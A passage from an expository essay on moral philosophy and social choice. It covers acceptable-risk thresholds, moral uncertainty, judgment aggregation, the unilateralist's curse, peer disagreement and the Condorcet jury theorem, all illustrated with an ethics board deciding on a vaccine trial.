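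The problem returns when several risks fall on the same person. If a volunteer joins two trials that each carry a 0.15% risk, each is within Chloe's limit, but the combined risk is about 0.3%. Michael Huemer also objected in 2010 that counting risks separately for each person favours spreading them widely. A 5% threshold would permit exposing 100 people to a 4% risk each, which would make it about 98% likely that someone was harmed, but not exposing one person to a 6% risk.

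Another approach keeps expected utility but caps the value of good consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Saving lives could then never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. But a 5% risk of killing one has an expected value of only −50, so saving enough people could justify it. The highest risk that could be justified this way is about 10%, because 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

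This gives the constraint great weight without an abrupt threshold, but it has its own problem near the upper limit. Suppose saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 75. Shooting one skier then scores 50 − (0.04 × 1,000) = 10, while shooting both scores 75 − 80 = −5. The rifleman should therefore shoot one skier and let the other kill ten people, even though the evidence about the two skiers is the same.

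Some philosophers reject the whole approach because imposing a risk may itself be wrong. Expected utility gives a harmless outcome the same value whether it was certain or lucky. Chloe, for example, may think that researchers wrong a volunteer by exposing her to a 1% risk of harm, even if she leaves the trial in perfect health.

### Acceptable risk when the principles are in doubt

People may be unsure both what an act will cause and which principle determines whether its risks are acceptable. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) lists several competing principles. Under one, a risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. Others require that the people exposed have given informed consent, that the risk belongs to a fair social system that benefits them, or that any damage can be repaired or compensated.

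To test the rules for moral uncertainty, he imagines a government choosing how far to lock down a country during the COVID-19 pandemic. For simplicity, he assumes the government knows what each policy would do and is unsure only how to evaluate the results.

| Policy | Utilitarian view (30%) | Social justice view (50%) | Libertarian view (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
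| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Expected choiceworthiness and My Favourite Theory both select the full lockdown. If each policy instead gets one point for ranking last on a view, two for ranking second and three for ranking first, the partial lockdown has the highest weighted total. A rule that selects the policy with the best worst-case score favours having no lockdown, which scores at least 10 on every view.

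The government could also choose the policy most likely to be permissible. In van de Poel's example, the utilitarian view permits no lockdown and a partial lockdown, the social justice view permits only a full lockdown, and the libertarian view permits only no lockdown. No lockdown and a full lockdown then each have a 50% chance of being permissible. But he notes that a utilitarian's line between permissible and impermissible policies may be arbitrary. If the utilitarian view permitted only its best policy, the partial lockdown, the chance that no lockdown was permissible would fall to 20%, and the full lockdown would be the most likely to be permissible.

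Van de Poel mainly objects that expected choiceworthiness does not let officials justify their decision. They should be able to give the moral reasons they think support it on balance. "The full lockdown scored 31" is not such a reason, and he thinks it becomes unclear how the reasons combine once officials weight them by credences. Defenders of the rule could reply that it gives a procedural justification, as a vote does. Van de Poel answers that a vote has democratic legitimacy, whereas this calculation uses one decision-maker's credences.

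The objection is strongest when officials announce only the total. In this example, they could also explain that 25 of the 31 points come from the view that gives special weight to protecting vulnerable people, that they find this view the most credible, and that they therefore accept the loss of liberty. Citizens who disagree would then know which judgments to dispute.

Van de Poel would rather decision-makers consider moral uncertainty from the start of their deliberations than add it at the end. Different moral views can then all contribute relevant reasons, instead of competing to be the one correct theory. Doubt can also create new reasons, such as reasons to take precautions or choose a policy that can be adjusted later. The ethics board could follow this advice by starting the trial with a few volunteers and reviewing it before enrolling more. This would help with doubts about the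 injury rate, but the first volunteers might still face a risk that Chloe thinks is impermissible.

He suggests a method adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Decision-makers imagine the possible outcomes of a choice, judge each one in retrospect from several moral viewpoints, and try to avoid any outcome that is unacceptable on a credible view. This is close to the Jansenist rule, except that it ignores views that are not credible. In the lockdown example, it would rule out every policy, because each one is unacceptable on at least one of the three views. Van de Poel accepts that decision-makers might then have to look for the least unacceptable outcome, perhaps with the help of decision theory. To do so, they would again need to compare how serious a wrong is on different moral views.

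## Combining several people's permissible sets into one

A group whose members have different permissible sets may need a single set that applies to all of them. There are three simple ways to combine the sets:

- *Intersection*: the group allows an option only if every member allows it.
- *Union*: the group allows an option if any member allows it.
- *Majority*: the group allows an option if more than half of its members allow it.

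Chloe is the only member of the ethics board whose permissible set excludes allowing the vaccine trial. The intersection therefore contains only refusing it, while under the other two rules the board may either allow or refuse the trial.

An intersection can leave a group with nothing it may do. If Ben thought the board had a duty to allow the trial, he and Chloe would have no permissible option in common. Majority rule can fail in the same way. If the three members had to choose between three trial designs, and each accepted a different one, no design would have a majority. A union contains something as long as at least one member permits something. Gaus's eligible set is also a kind of intersection, but it contains the rules that everyone prefers to having no rule.

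### Voting on verdicts or on premises

If the board takes a majority vote, it allows the trial by two to one. It could instead settle the risk and the limit separately and derive its verdict from the results. If it uses medians (the middle values), the risk is 1% and the limit is 0.2%, so it would have to refuse. If it uses averages, as before, the risk (0.7%) is within the limit (0.8%), so it could allow the trial. But averages are sensitive to extreme opinions. If Ben's limit were 1.6% instead of 2%, the average limit would fall to 0.67% and the board would have to refuse, although Ben would still vote to allow the trial.

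The conflict between the medians and the vote does not depend on the exact figures. It also appears when the members answer yes or no to each question:

| | The injury rate is 1% | A 1% risk is impermissible | The trial is impermissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana answers no to the first question because she puts the rate at 0.1%. A majority accepts each premise, and together the premises imply that the trial is impermissible, but a majority denies that conclusion.

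In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade a certain act and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on each premise, but not if it votes directly on the verdict. Legal scholars call this conflict the *doctrinal paradox*, and according to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), they have found no clear-cut solution. A judge deciding alone never faces the problem, because both methods then give the same verdict.

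Voting on premises gives a group consistent reasons that it can state and others can challenge. It also avoids relying on a majority like Ana and Ben, who agree on a verdict for conflicting reasons, much as in spurious unanimity. But neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each premise has a correct answer, and each board member has an independent 75% chance of getting it right. If both premises are true, the trial is impermissible, and a vote on premises gives the right verdict 71% of the time, compared with 59% for a vote on verdicts. If only one premise is true, the trial is permissible, and a vote on premises is right 87% of the time, compared with 91% for a vote on verdicts. Voting on verdicts makes it harder to reject a trial because the same majority must accept both premises.

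With more premises, the board could even reject a trial that all its members would allow. Suppose a trial is impermissible if and only if it is risky, the volunteers do not understand the risk, and there is a safer way to test the vaccine. Ana denies the first claim, Ben the second and Chloe the third, and each accepts the other two. All three would allow the trial, but a majority accepts each claim, so a board that votes on the claims separately would reject it. *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2007) identifies the logical connections between propositions under which a group can decide each premise separately and respect unanimous conclusions only by giving all the power to one person or a fixed subgroup.

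A more general theorem applies even without a distinction between premises and conclusions. It assumes that a group accepts any consistent judgements from its members, reaches complete and consistent judgements of its own, and adopts every judgement its members all share. It also assumes *independence*, meaning that the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on its members' judgements on that proposition. For propositions connected like the court's or the board's, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions. Voting on premises avoids dictatorship by giving up independence for the verdict.

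### Whether the same people should vote on both premises

Once a board separates the premises, it can have different people vote on each one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mentions two grounds for giving someone a vote on a shared decision, which are that the person is competent to evaluate it or will be affected by it. Competence is the natural ground for a vote on the injury rate. A volunteer's stake in the trial seems to give her some claim to a say over how much risk is acceptable, though it does not make her estimate of the injury rate more accurate.

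Having different people vote on the risk and the limit would also reduce one incentive to misreport. If the board used medians, Ben could get the trial approved by pretending to accept Ana's estimate of 0.1%, which would then become the median. He could not do this if epidemiologists estimated the risk. But Ana could still get the trial approved by pretending to accept Ben's limit. The epidemiologists would also have great power over the verdict once the limit was fixed.

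American obscenity law already applies different tests to different premises. Under a 1973 Supreme Court decision, a work loses constitutional protection only if it appeals to a "prurient" (unhealthily sexual) interest, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors judge the first two by their community's standards and the third by what a reasonable person would find, so a work's value does not depend on how many local people accept it. The courts have never explained how a community's standard depends on the standards of its members.

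### Why a fair boundary may forbid almost nothing

Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*, asks which rules could combine individual standards fairly. Each person sorts all possible works into obscene and not obscene, and the rule produces a community standard of the same kind. Neither a person nor the community may classify every work as obscene. Miller proposes four axioms:

- *Homogeneity*: if everyone has the same standard, it is the community's standard.
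- *Responsiveness*: if everyone's standard stays as permissive as before or becomes more so, the community's standard does not forbid anything new.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person holds which standard.
- *Neutrality*: the rule does not favour any work, so if everyone swaps their judgements about two works, the community's judgements swap too.

Miller proves that if each person permits at least as many works as the community has members, a rule with these properties can forbid a work only when everyone would forbid it. The community's permissible set is then the union of its members' permissible sets.

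To prove this, suppose everyone relaxes their standard until they permit every work that anyone permitted before. They now agree, so by homogeneity the community forbids exactly the works that nobody originally permitted. By responsiveness, the community also forbade those works before anyone relaxed their standard.

Next, take any work that Ana permits. Suppose everyone becomes stricter, so that Ana permits only that work and each other person permits only one work, with no two people permitting the same one. Anonymity and neutrality require the community to treat all these works alike. It already forbids every other work and cannot forbid everything, so it must permit all of these. By responsiveness, it must also have permitted Ana's work under the original, more permissive standards.

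Attempts to fix majority rule break one axiom or another. Suppose a group follows the majority, but permits whatever any member permits when the majority would forbid everything. Ana permits only X, Ben only Y and Chloe only Z, so the group permits all three. If Ana then also permits Y, Y has a majority and the group forbids X and Z, although nobody has become less tolerant. Always permitting the Bible would avoid the need for a fallback but break neutrality, and letting the president permit works unilaterally would break anonymity.

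A union would make convictions almost impossible, since one tolerant member of the community, perhaps the defendant, could prevent them. In *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024), Miller therefore concludes that community standards, as the courts imagine them, "do not and cannot exist". The law could accept a union, give up an axiom, or stop basing the boundary on people's judgements, as Canada did when it adopted a test based on harm. The theorem does identify a possible standard, the union, so Miller's conclusion follows only if one insists on all four axioms and also rejects the union as too permissive.

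The theorem is less of a problem for a limit on risk, because its proof relies on cases in which people permit entirely different things. If the board agreed on the injury rate of every possible trial, and each member permitted all trials up to some rate, the member with the highest limit would permit everything the others did. Majority rule would then set the limit at the median, 0.2%, and could never forbid everything. So a group may find its boundary disputes easier to settle if it resolves its factual disputes first. This works only if risk is the only issue. If Ben objected to paying volunteers and Chloe to infecting young adults, their permissible sets would no longer fit on one scale. Miller points out that nobody has found such a scale for obscenity.

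### Boundaries that concern one person

Some boundaries concern what a particular person may do, and that person's own opinion may deserve extra weight. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, study a related problem, in which the members of a society must decide which of them belong to a group, such as a nationality or religion. Each member has an opinion about everyone, including herself. Kasher and Rubinstein prove that only self-identification satisfies five axioms:

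- *Consensus*: the society adopts any opinion about a person that everyone shares.
- *Symmetry*: two people in matching positions, both as judges and as people judged, get the same result.
- *Monotonicity*: extra support cannot cause a person's exclusion.
- *Independence*: a person's result depends only on the opinions about her and on everyone else's results.
- *The liberal principle*: if anyone counts herself in, the group cannot be empty, and if anyone counts herself out, it cannot include everyone.

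To see why, suppose a rule excludes Dora although she counts herself in. If everyone else stops supporting her, monotonicity keeps her out. Call the people who are in at this point the insiders. Now suppose that Dora and each insider count only themselves in, while the remaining people count nobody in. Consensus excludes the remaining people. Symmetry requires the same result for Dora and all the insiders, and the liberal principle doesn't allow all of them to be out, so Dora is in. But neither the opinions about Dora nor the results for everyone else have changed, so independence requires her to be out. This contradiction shows that no such rule exists, and a similar argument covers people who count themselves out.

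Kasher and Rubinstein do not conclude that self-identification is always right. Someone who dislikes the result can reject one of the axioms. The liberal principle is an obvious candidate, since few people think that declaring yourself a surgeon should make you one. Without that principle, the intersection rule, which includes only the people whom everyone counts as members, satisfies the remaining axioms.

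*Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler 1998) applies the model to rights, such as the right to read a certain book. It describes a family of rules, called *consent rules* in the published version (2003). A person's opinion of her own case stands if at least s people, including her, share it; otherwise the opposite opinion prevails. In a group of five, s = 1 lets her decide alone, s = 2 requires one other person to agree with her, and s = 3 is majority rule.

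These are the only rules that satisfy a stronger independence axiom, symmetry, monotonicity and *duality*. Under the stronger independence axiom, a person's result depends only on opinions about her. With symmetry, it depends only on her own opinion and the number of others who agree with her. Monotonicity then implies a threshold for how many others must agree. Duality requires the same result whether people list who has the right or who lacks it, so the threshold is the same for claiming the right as for declining it.

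These axioms allow a rule to give a person special authority over her own case, because symmetry preserves the connection between a person and her own conduct, but none of them requires it. If the rule also had to ignore that connection, only majority rule would satisfy the axioms for groups with an odd number of members, and no rule would for groups with an even number.

Letting people decide for themselves can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative. In an example from Samet and Schmeidler, a man wants to read a book but cares more that a woman should read it. She does not want to read it but cares more that he should not. If each decides alone, only he reads it, although both would prefer that only she read it.

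A consent rule could determine which adults may volunteer for the vaccine trial. It would not settle Ben and Chloe's dispute, because Chloe's limit is on what researchers may do to a volunteer. Ben and Chloe would first have to agree on whether they are judging the volunteers' conduct or the researchers'.

### Sorting acts into more than two categories

A group may want to classify acts as required, optional or forbidden. Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, consider groups that sort objects into three or more categories, where neither the members nor the group may leave a category empty. They prove that if the group adopts every unanimous classification and classifies each object only by its members' opinions about that object, one member must be a dictator.

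Maniquet and Mongin's proof uses *decisive* sets of members, whose agreement about any act settles how the group classifies it. They first show that the group can forbid only acts that somebody forbids. Suppose that nobody forbids any act except x or y. Since no category may be empty, the group must forbid at least one of them, so if it doesn't forbid x, it must forbid y. Using cases like this, they show that a set of members who can settle how the group classifies one act in certain circumstances is decisive. They also show that the overlap of two decisive sets is decisive, and that however one divides the group in two, one part is decisive. One can therefore keep narrowing a decisive set until it contains a single person.

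Kasher and Rubinstein give the corresponding result for two categories. Taking the union of the members' permissible sets avoids this result because Miller requires the community to permit at least one act but doesn't require it to forbid any. If a group must do both, a union can fail, since it forbids nothing when every act is permitted by at least one member.

The independence axiom is the easiest to question. Samet and Schmeidler note that it makes no sense when voters elect a committee of fixed size, because whether one candidate should win depends on the others. Similarly, a board might reject a trial because a safer design would answer the same question. But without independence, it is harder to tell whether people are reporting their opinions honestly.

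### What each position gives up

A group that used any of the five positions to draw its boundary would have to give up at least one of these axioms.

| Position | Axiom given up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only factual doubt matters | Homogeneity | If everyone shared a false limit, the true limit would still apply |
| Weigh moral views by probability | Neutrality | Two acts with the same opponents can get different results if one would be a graver wrong |
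| Bargain or vote | Independence | Members can trade support on one act for support on another |
| Pool probabilities and values separately | Unanimity | The group can reject an act that everyone would allow |
| Justify rules to everyone | Anonymity | The objections of unreasonable people do not count |

Public justification allows a government to ban an act only if everyone who counts as reasonable has reason to accept the ban, so among those people it comes close to Miller's rule. Miller considers a similar test for juries, which would convict only if every reasonable person in the community would find the work obscene. The test is circular if whether a person counts as reasonable depends partly on her opinion of the work.

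### When one mistake is enough

A union can satisfy Miller's axioms and still be a poor way to avoid mistakes. Suppose five judges consider an impermissible act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly allowing it. A union allows the act if any judge does, so the chance that the group allows it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With N judges who each have an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 100% as N grows. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

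The curse can occur even when nobody is selfish or biased. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite mistake, because it can forbid permissible acts. If an act is permissible and each of five judges independently has a 10% chance of wrongly forbidding it, the intersection of their permissible sets excludes it 41% of the time. In Norse myth, Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

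| Votes needed to allow the act | Chance of allowing an impermissible act | Chance of blocking a permissible act |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

A group can choose its threshold according to which mistake is worse. An ethics board might require four votes to expose volunteers to a serious risk, while a court might let a single juror prevent a conviction for obscenity. The figures hold only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty study or grew up with the same prejudice, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and no threshold would help much.

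People who understand the curse can also correct for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers scientists who must each decide whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper. A scientist's decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others probably had doubts, so she should be less confident in her own judgement. Suppose that there are 15 scientists, that each has a 75% chance of judging the paper correctly, and that publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a safe one. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own judgement, there is a 99% chance that someone will publish it. If they reason strategically, each scientist who favours publication goes ahead only about 15% of the time, and the risk falls to about 43%. With a majority vote, it is below 2%.

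Bostrom and colleagues likewise suggest that people should sometimes act on the majority's view, even if they keep their own opinion. They acknowledge that this might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that in most fields the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that independent action may have done more good than harm in the past, because people were otherwise too deferential. But a group that expects its members to be too cautious could lower its voting threshold without letting any one of them decide alone.

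The curse also requires a right answer that the judges can get wrong. There clearly is one for the injury rate, but for Ben and Chloe's limits it depends on whether people can be mistaken about a moral boundary.

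## Whether a moral boundary is something people can be wrong about

If there is a correct limit on the risk to volunteers that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, then Ben's and Chloe's opinions are evidence about it, just as Ana's and Chloe's estimates are evidence about the injury rate. The board should then ask who is more likely to be right. If there is no such limit, Ben and Chloe are making competing claims, and the board should ask how to treat them both fairly.

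Economists usually treat values as tastes. The no-betting condition of Gilboa and colleagues, for instance, relies on the premise that tastes cannot be wrong. Moral judgements fit this premise badly. Ben would not argue with Chloe about whether she likes bananas, but he does give her reasons to accept a 2% limit, and he thinks she is mistaken if she rejects them. People change their moral views after hearing an argument and then regret what they used to think. They also ask for moral advice, which is partly why ethics boards exist. In these ways a moral judgement is more like a forecast of the oil price than a taste for fruit. But a forecast can eventually be checked against the actual price, while no later event will settle whether Ben or Chloe is right about the limit.

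The five positions depend to different degrees on whether people can be wrong about moral limits. Externalists tell people to follow the true moral principles whatever they believe, so their view requires that such principles exist. Expected choiceworthiness requires Chloe's 70% to be a credence in something that could be true. A group has less reason to pool probabilities and values separately if people can be wrong about limits, since it could then give more weight to better judges of limits, as it might with estimates of risk. Bargaining works either way, because the imaginary delegates can represent possible truths or competing interests. One can also defend public justification simply as a way to respect people who disagree. But Barrett and Schmidt's first argument for it, that reasonable objectors may well be right, works only if there is something to be right about.

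### What disagreement shows about moral truth

Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, argues against the common view that widespread moral disagreement shows that there are no objective moral truths. Ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and people now think it wrong, but this shows only that no truth about slavery has always been accepted by everyone. The Greeks could have been mistaken. Enoch adds that if it is arrogant to call another culture's morality wrong, as is also commonly thought, that may be a reason to watch what one says, but it is not evidence about whether moral truths exist.

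The philosopher J. L. Mackie made a more serious argument, that moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts. But it does make people's judgements weaker evidence about those facts. If Ben's limit comes entirely from the habits of the hospital where he trained, it is weak evidence about the correct limit, even if there is one, and the same applies to Chloe's.

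### Disagreement between equals

If people can be wrong about a moral boundary, how far should one person's opinion move another's? Philosophers have mostly discussed this for *epistemic peers*, people who are equally good at judging the matter. *Conciliationists* think someone who disagrees with a peer should become less confident. Others think it can be reasonable to stay just as confident.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends conciliation with a horse race example. Two friends watch a race, and each thinks that if they disagree about the winner, they are equally likely to be mistaken. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B won. Elga thinks each should now consider the two horses equally likely to have won.

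Suppose instead that the first friend could reasonably stay 70% confident whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right in about 70 of them and her friend in about 30. She would then have strong evidence that she was the better judge without having been told the result of any race, which Elga considers absurd.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended the rival view that whoever assessed the evidence correctly may keep their original conclusion. Elga answers that the absurdity remains even if the first friend is the better judge, because comparing her verdicts with her friend's gives her no evidence that she is.

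In David Christensen's restaurant case, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first can surely trust her own answer. Elga agrees, and his rule allows it, although the case seems to count against him. The rule depends on what she would have expected before doing the sum. She would have expected that if her friend's answer struck her as insane, her friend had probably made the mistake. If her friend found her answer equally insane, and each had been right in about half of such cases, she should go back to even odds.

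Chloe may react to a 2% limit as the diner reacts to $280, since it would allow researchers to seriously injure one volunteer in fifty. But Ben may be just as appalled by a limit that delays a vaccine while people die. Ben and Chloe cannot find out how reliable such reactions have been, as the diners can by checking the sum.

### How to recognise a moral equal

People can apply Elga's rule only after judging how reliable someone is, and he offers no general method for doing that. The judgement must also be independent of the dispute. Chloe can't judge Ben less reliable for accepting a 2% limit, because that is the opinion in dispute.

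Chloe could instead judge Ben by his other moral views. If she thinks he is wrong about paying volunteers and about experiments on animals, she might conclude that he is a poor judge of research ethics. Ben could dismiss her on the same grounds. *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness* (2016) warns that this approach could license dogmatism. The approach also gives too much importance to how people divide up their disputes. Ben's view on payment counts against him if payment and risk are separate issues, but Chloe has to ignore it if they are parts of one dispute about consent.

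If Chloe ignored every moral view that she and Ben dispute, she might have little evidence about his moral judgement except that he is clever, honest and careful. Those qualities do not guarantee good moral judgement, so she would have no independent grounds for ranking him either below herself or as her equal.

Sarah McGrath holds that you don't know something if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. This principle doesn't require proof that the two of you are equally reliable. She concludes that many people lack knowledge about contested matters such as capital punishment and eating meat. She exempts the belief that pain is bad, because she treats the few who deny it as outliers, not peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that clear majorities of experts agree even on several contested questions, so McGrath's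 argument may apply to fewer beliefs than she suggests. But it would be risky to dismiss all outliers, since an early opponent of slavery could have been one.

Critics object that conciliation would leave people with almost no moral convictions. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, denies this. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, replies that the objection relies on an idealised notion of a peer. Two diners know they are working from the same bill, but people in an ethical dispute often do not know what the other person counts as evidence. Kuespert, in *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism*, argues that rejecting conciliation would itself threaten moral convictions. People rely on the agreement of others to support many of their moral beliefs, and he argues that agreement can support a belief only if disagreement can weaken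 it.

*Why A Good Judge of Peerhood is Hard to Find* (Betts 2023) discusses the difficulty of finding peers as a problem for real disagreements in general, but the difficulty is worse in moral disputes. Chloe could compare Ana's past estimates with what happened in twenty earlier trials, and so begin to work out how much weight to give Ana's next estimate. No such record exists for Ben's limits or for Chloe's own, so although she has a reason to be less sure of her limit, she has no good way to calculate how much less.

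### Voting as a way to find the right answer

If boundaries can be mistaken, a group may be better at finding them than its members are. The best-known argument for this is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, named after the French mathematician and politician who published it in 1785. Suppose three judges must choose between two answers, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

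- All three right = 0.6³ = 21.6%
- Exactly two right = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%
- Correct majority = 64.8%

The advantage grows with the size of the group. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, reports that 100 voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority about 85% of the time, and 600 such voters do so more than 99% of the time. In its classical form, the theorem has three main conditions:

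- *Competence*: each voter is more than 50% likely to be right, and all are equally likely to be.
- *Independence*: voters do not copy one another or share sources of error.
- *Sincerity*: voters choose the answer they believe is correct, and do not vote strategically.

Mathematicians have relaxed some of these assumptions. Voters may differ in competence if their average is above 50%, and their votes may be somewhat correlated. But if the average falls below 50%, perhaps because of a common prejudice, larger groups are more likely to be wrong. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and a very large group of such voters is almost certain to be wrong.

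Equal votes are not always best either. Mulligan's *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making* describes three doctors who must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save their patient. Two are trainees with a 70% chance of being right, and the third is a specialist with an 85% chance. The most accurate rule gives each doctor a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the doctor is right. Each trainee gets a weight of 0.85 and the specialist gets 1.73, so the specialist outvotes both trainees. This raises the chance of choosing the right treatment only from 84.7%, under a simple majority, to 85%. Even so, a trainee who objected that the unequal weights were unfair would be overlooking the patient's interest in the most accurate decision.

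The board could use such weights for the injury rate if it had records of its members' past estimates. For the limit, it would have to guess each member's reliability. If nobody can be wrong about the limit, there is no p to put in the formula, and equal votes may be the fairest choice.

### A dilemma for defenders of democracy

Some political philosophers use the jury theorem to argue that democracies tend to make correct decisions. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend this argument at length and think it can work with several accounts of what makes a political decision correct. Schamberger argues that it fails on each account they suggest.

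The first is moral realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on what people think. If two parliaments of 600 members each met the theorem's conditions, and each member was right 55% of the time, the parliaments would give opposite answers to the same question less than 2% of the time. Real parliaments disagree far more often, for example about same-sex marriage, euthanasia and drugs. Schamberger concludes that the theorem's conditions do not generally hold for such decisions.

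One reply is that the right policy depends on local circumstances. A country might have good reason to delay a reform that would cause a violent backlash. Schamberger accepts this but doubts that it explains most of the differences. He imagines British and American legislators exchanging seats after living in each other's countries long enough to know them well. He expects the British to spend more on health care and cut prison sentences in America, and the Americans to change British policy in the opposite direction, even though neither country's circumstances would have changed.

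Another reply is that democracies are slowly converging on the truth. But Schamberger notes that they have also converged on things that many philosophers consider mistakes, such as tighter restrictions on asylum.

The other accounts drop the idea of moral facts that hold everywhere. On *conventionalism*, a decision is correct if the community's prevailing values recommend it. On *majoritarianism*, it is correct if it is right from the majority's point of view. Representatives could easily be competent in this sense by consulting an opinion poll, but many vote for other reasons, such as party loyalty, conscience or their own idea of the national interest, so their votes do not reliably match what the community or the majority thinks. These accounts also make it hard to criticise a popular decision. If most people in a country disapprove of same-sex marriage, a majoritarian has to accept that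 banning it is correct there.

The argument against the realist version is strong, but it does not show which condition fails. Legislators in one country share a culture, a press and often a party line. Even if each is more likely than not to be right, their mistakes may be so closely related that 600 votes provide little more evidence than a handful. An ethics board could reduce this problem by choosing members with different backgrounds, but a board of three members who are each right 60% of the time could not expect to be right much more than 64.8% of the time.

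### What political disagreement is about

Mulligan asks what people are doing when they disagree about politics. When friends with different tastes choose a restaurant, they aim to treat everyone's preference fairly. When three doctors debate, they are instead looking for the right answer. Mulligan thinks most, and perhaps all, political disputes are like the doctors' debate.

Some disputes turn out to be about facts. Mulligan thinks opponents of climate policy mostly doubt that the climate is changing, and would accept that a government should act if it were. Disputes about abortion are more openly moral, but both sides believe there is a right answer, which is why they argue so fiercely. Even a choice between funding a library and a ballet company can become a search for the truth if residents agree to choose whichever would make the city happier. Mulligan adds that people share enough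 of a goal if they all want the just policy, even if they disagree about what justice is.

Mulligan concludes that people should sometimes defer to a procedure they expect to decide against them. In his example, Sally has studied the arguments about abortion as carefully as anyone could. If the government offered to let her decide the law alone, Mulligan thinks she should refuse, even if she expected a majority to choose what she considers the wrong policy. In his view, her duty is to support the method most likely to find the right answer, and a large group may be better at finding it than she is.

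The examples are good evidence that people treat political questions as having right answers, but they don't show that such answers exist. Sally's deference also depends on the majority being more reliable than she is, which Schamberger doubts. A thin goal may not help a group choose, either. Ben and Chloe both want the just limit, but the board can't use that shared goal to measure which of them is better at finding it.

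Mulligan believes some goods cannot be measured against each other. He borrows the example of a military commander who can protect either the cathedral at Chartres or the lives of some of his soldiers. If there is no correct trade-off between great art and human life, the commander's choice has no right answer. A fair vote might not settle it, because fairness would be one more good to weigh against the cathedral and the lives.

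### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

If there are no objective moral facts, it is unclear what Chloe's 70% credence in her own limit could be about. Some non-realists have a simple answer. A relativist can say that Chloe is unsure what her own moral standards imply, which is possible because people often fail to see the consequences of what they accept. A conventionalist can say that she is unsure what her community values. In both cases, her moral uncertainty is uncertainty about people, and evidence such as a survey might reduce it.

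Whether Ben's opinion is evidence then depends on whose standards are at issue. If he and Chloe share the same basic standards, one of them may have misapplied those standards, and Chloe can learn from Ben just as Ana can learn from Chloe about the injury rate. If their standards differ, each may be right by their own. Some relativists add that people can still disagree about a single claim, whose truth depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. Ben and Chloe would then each be mistaken when assessed by the other's standards.

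*Non-cognitivists*, who think that moral judgements are attitudes such as approval or desire, face a harder problem. Some of them deny that these attitudes are beliefs. A moral judgement can vary both in how wrong the person thinks an act is and in how sure they are, but a dislike seems to vary only in strength. Chloe's mild dislike of the trial might correspond to certainty that it is slightly wrong or to a small suspicion that it is very wrong. Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires distinguishing between the two.

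A non-cognitivist could say that being unsure means having an attitude that would easily change with further thought. On this view, Chloe has a reason to keep thinking, and to listen to Ben in case he changes her mind. But it is doubtful that an attitude's instability can serve as a probability. If it can't, a non-cognitivist might prefer bargaining, which can treat Chloe's conflicting attitudes as parties that need a compromise.

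### When no fact settles where the line is

People can also know everything relevant and still find that an act is neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) describes someone at a party who told Mary that he would vote for her. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so what he said is a borderline case of a promise. He now thinks Fred is the better candidate. If he ought to vote for Mary only if he promised to, it is unclear whether he may vote for Fred instead.

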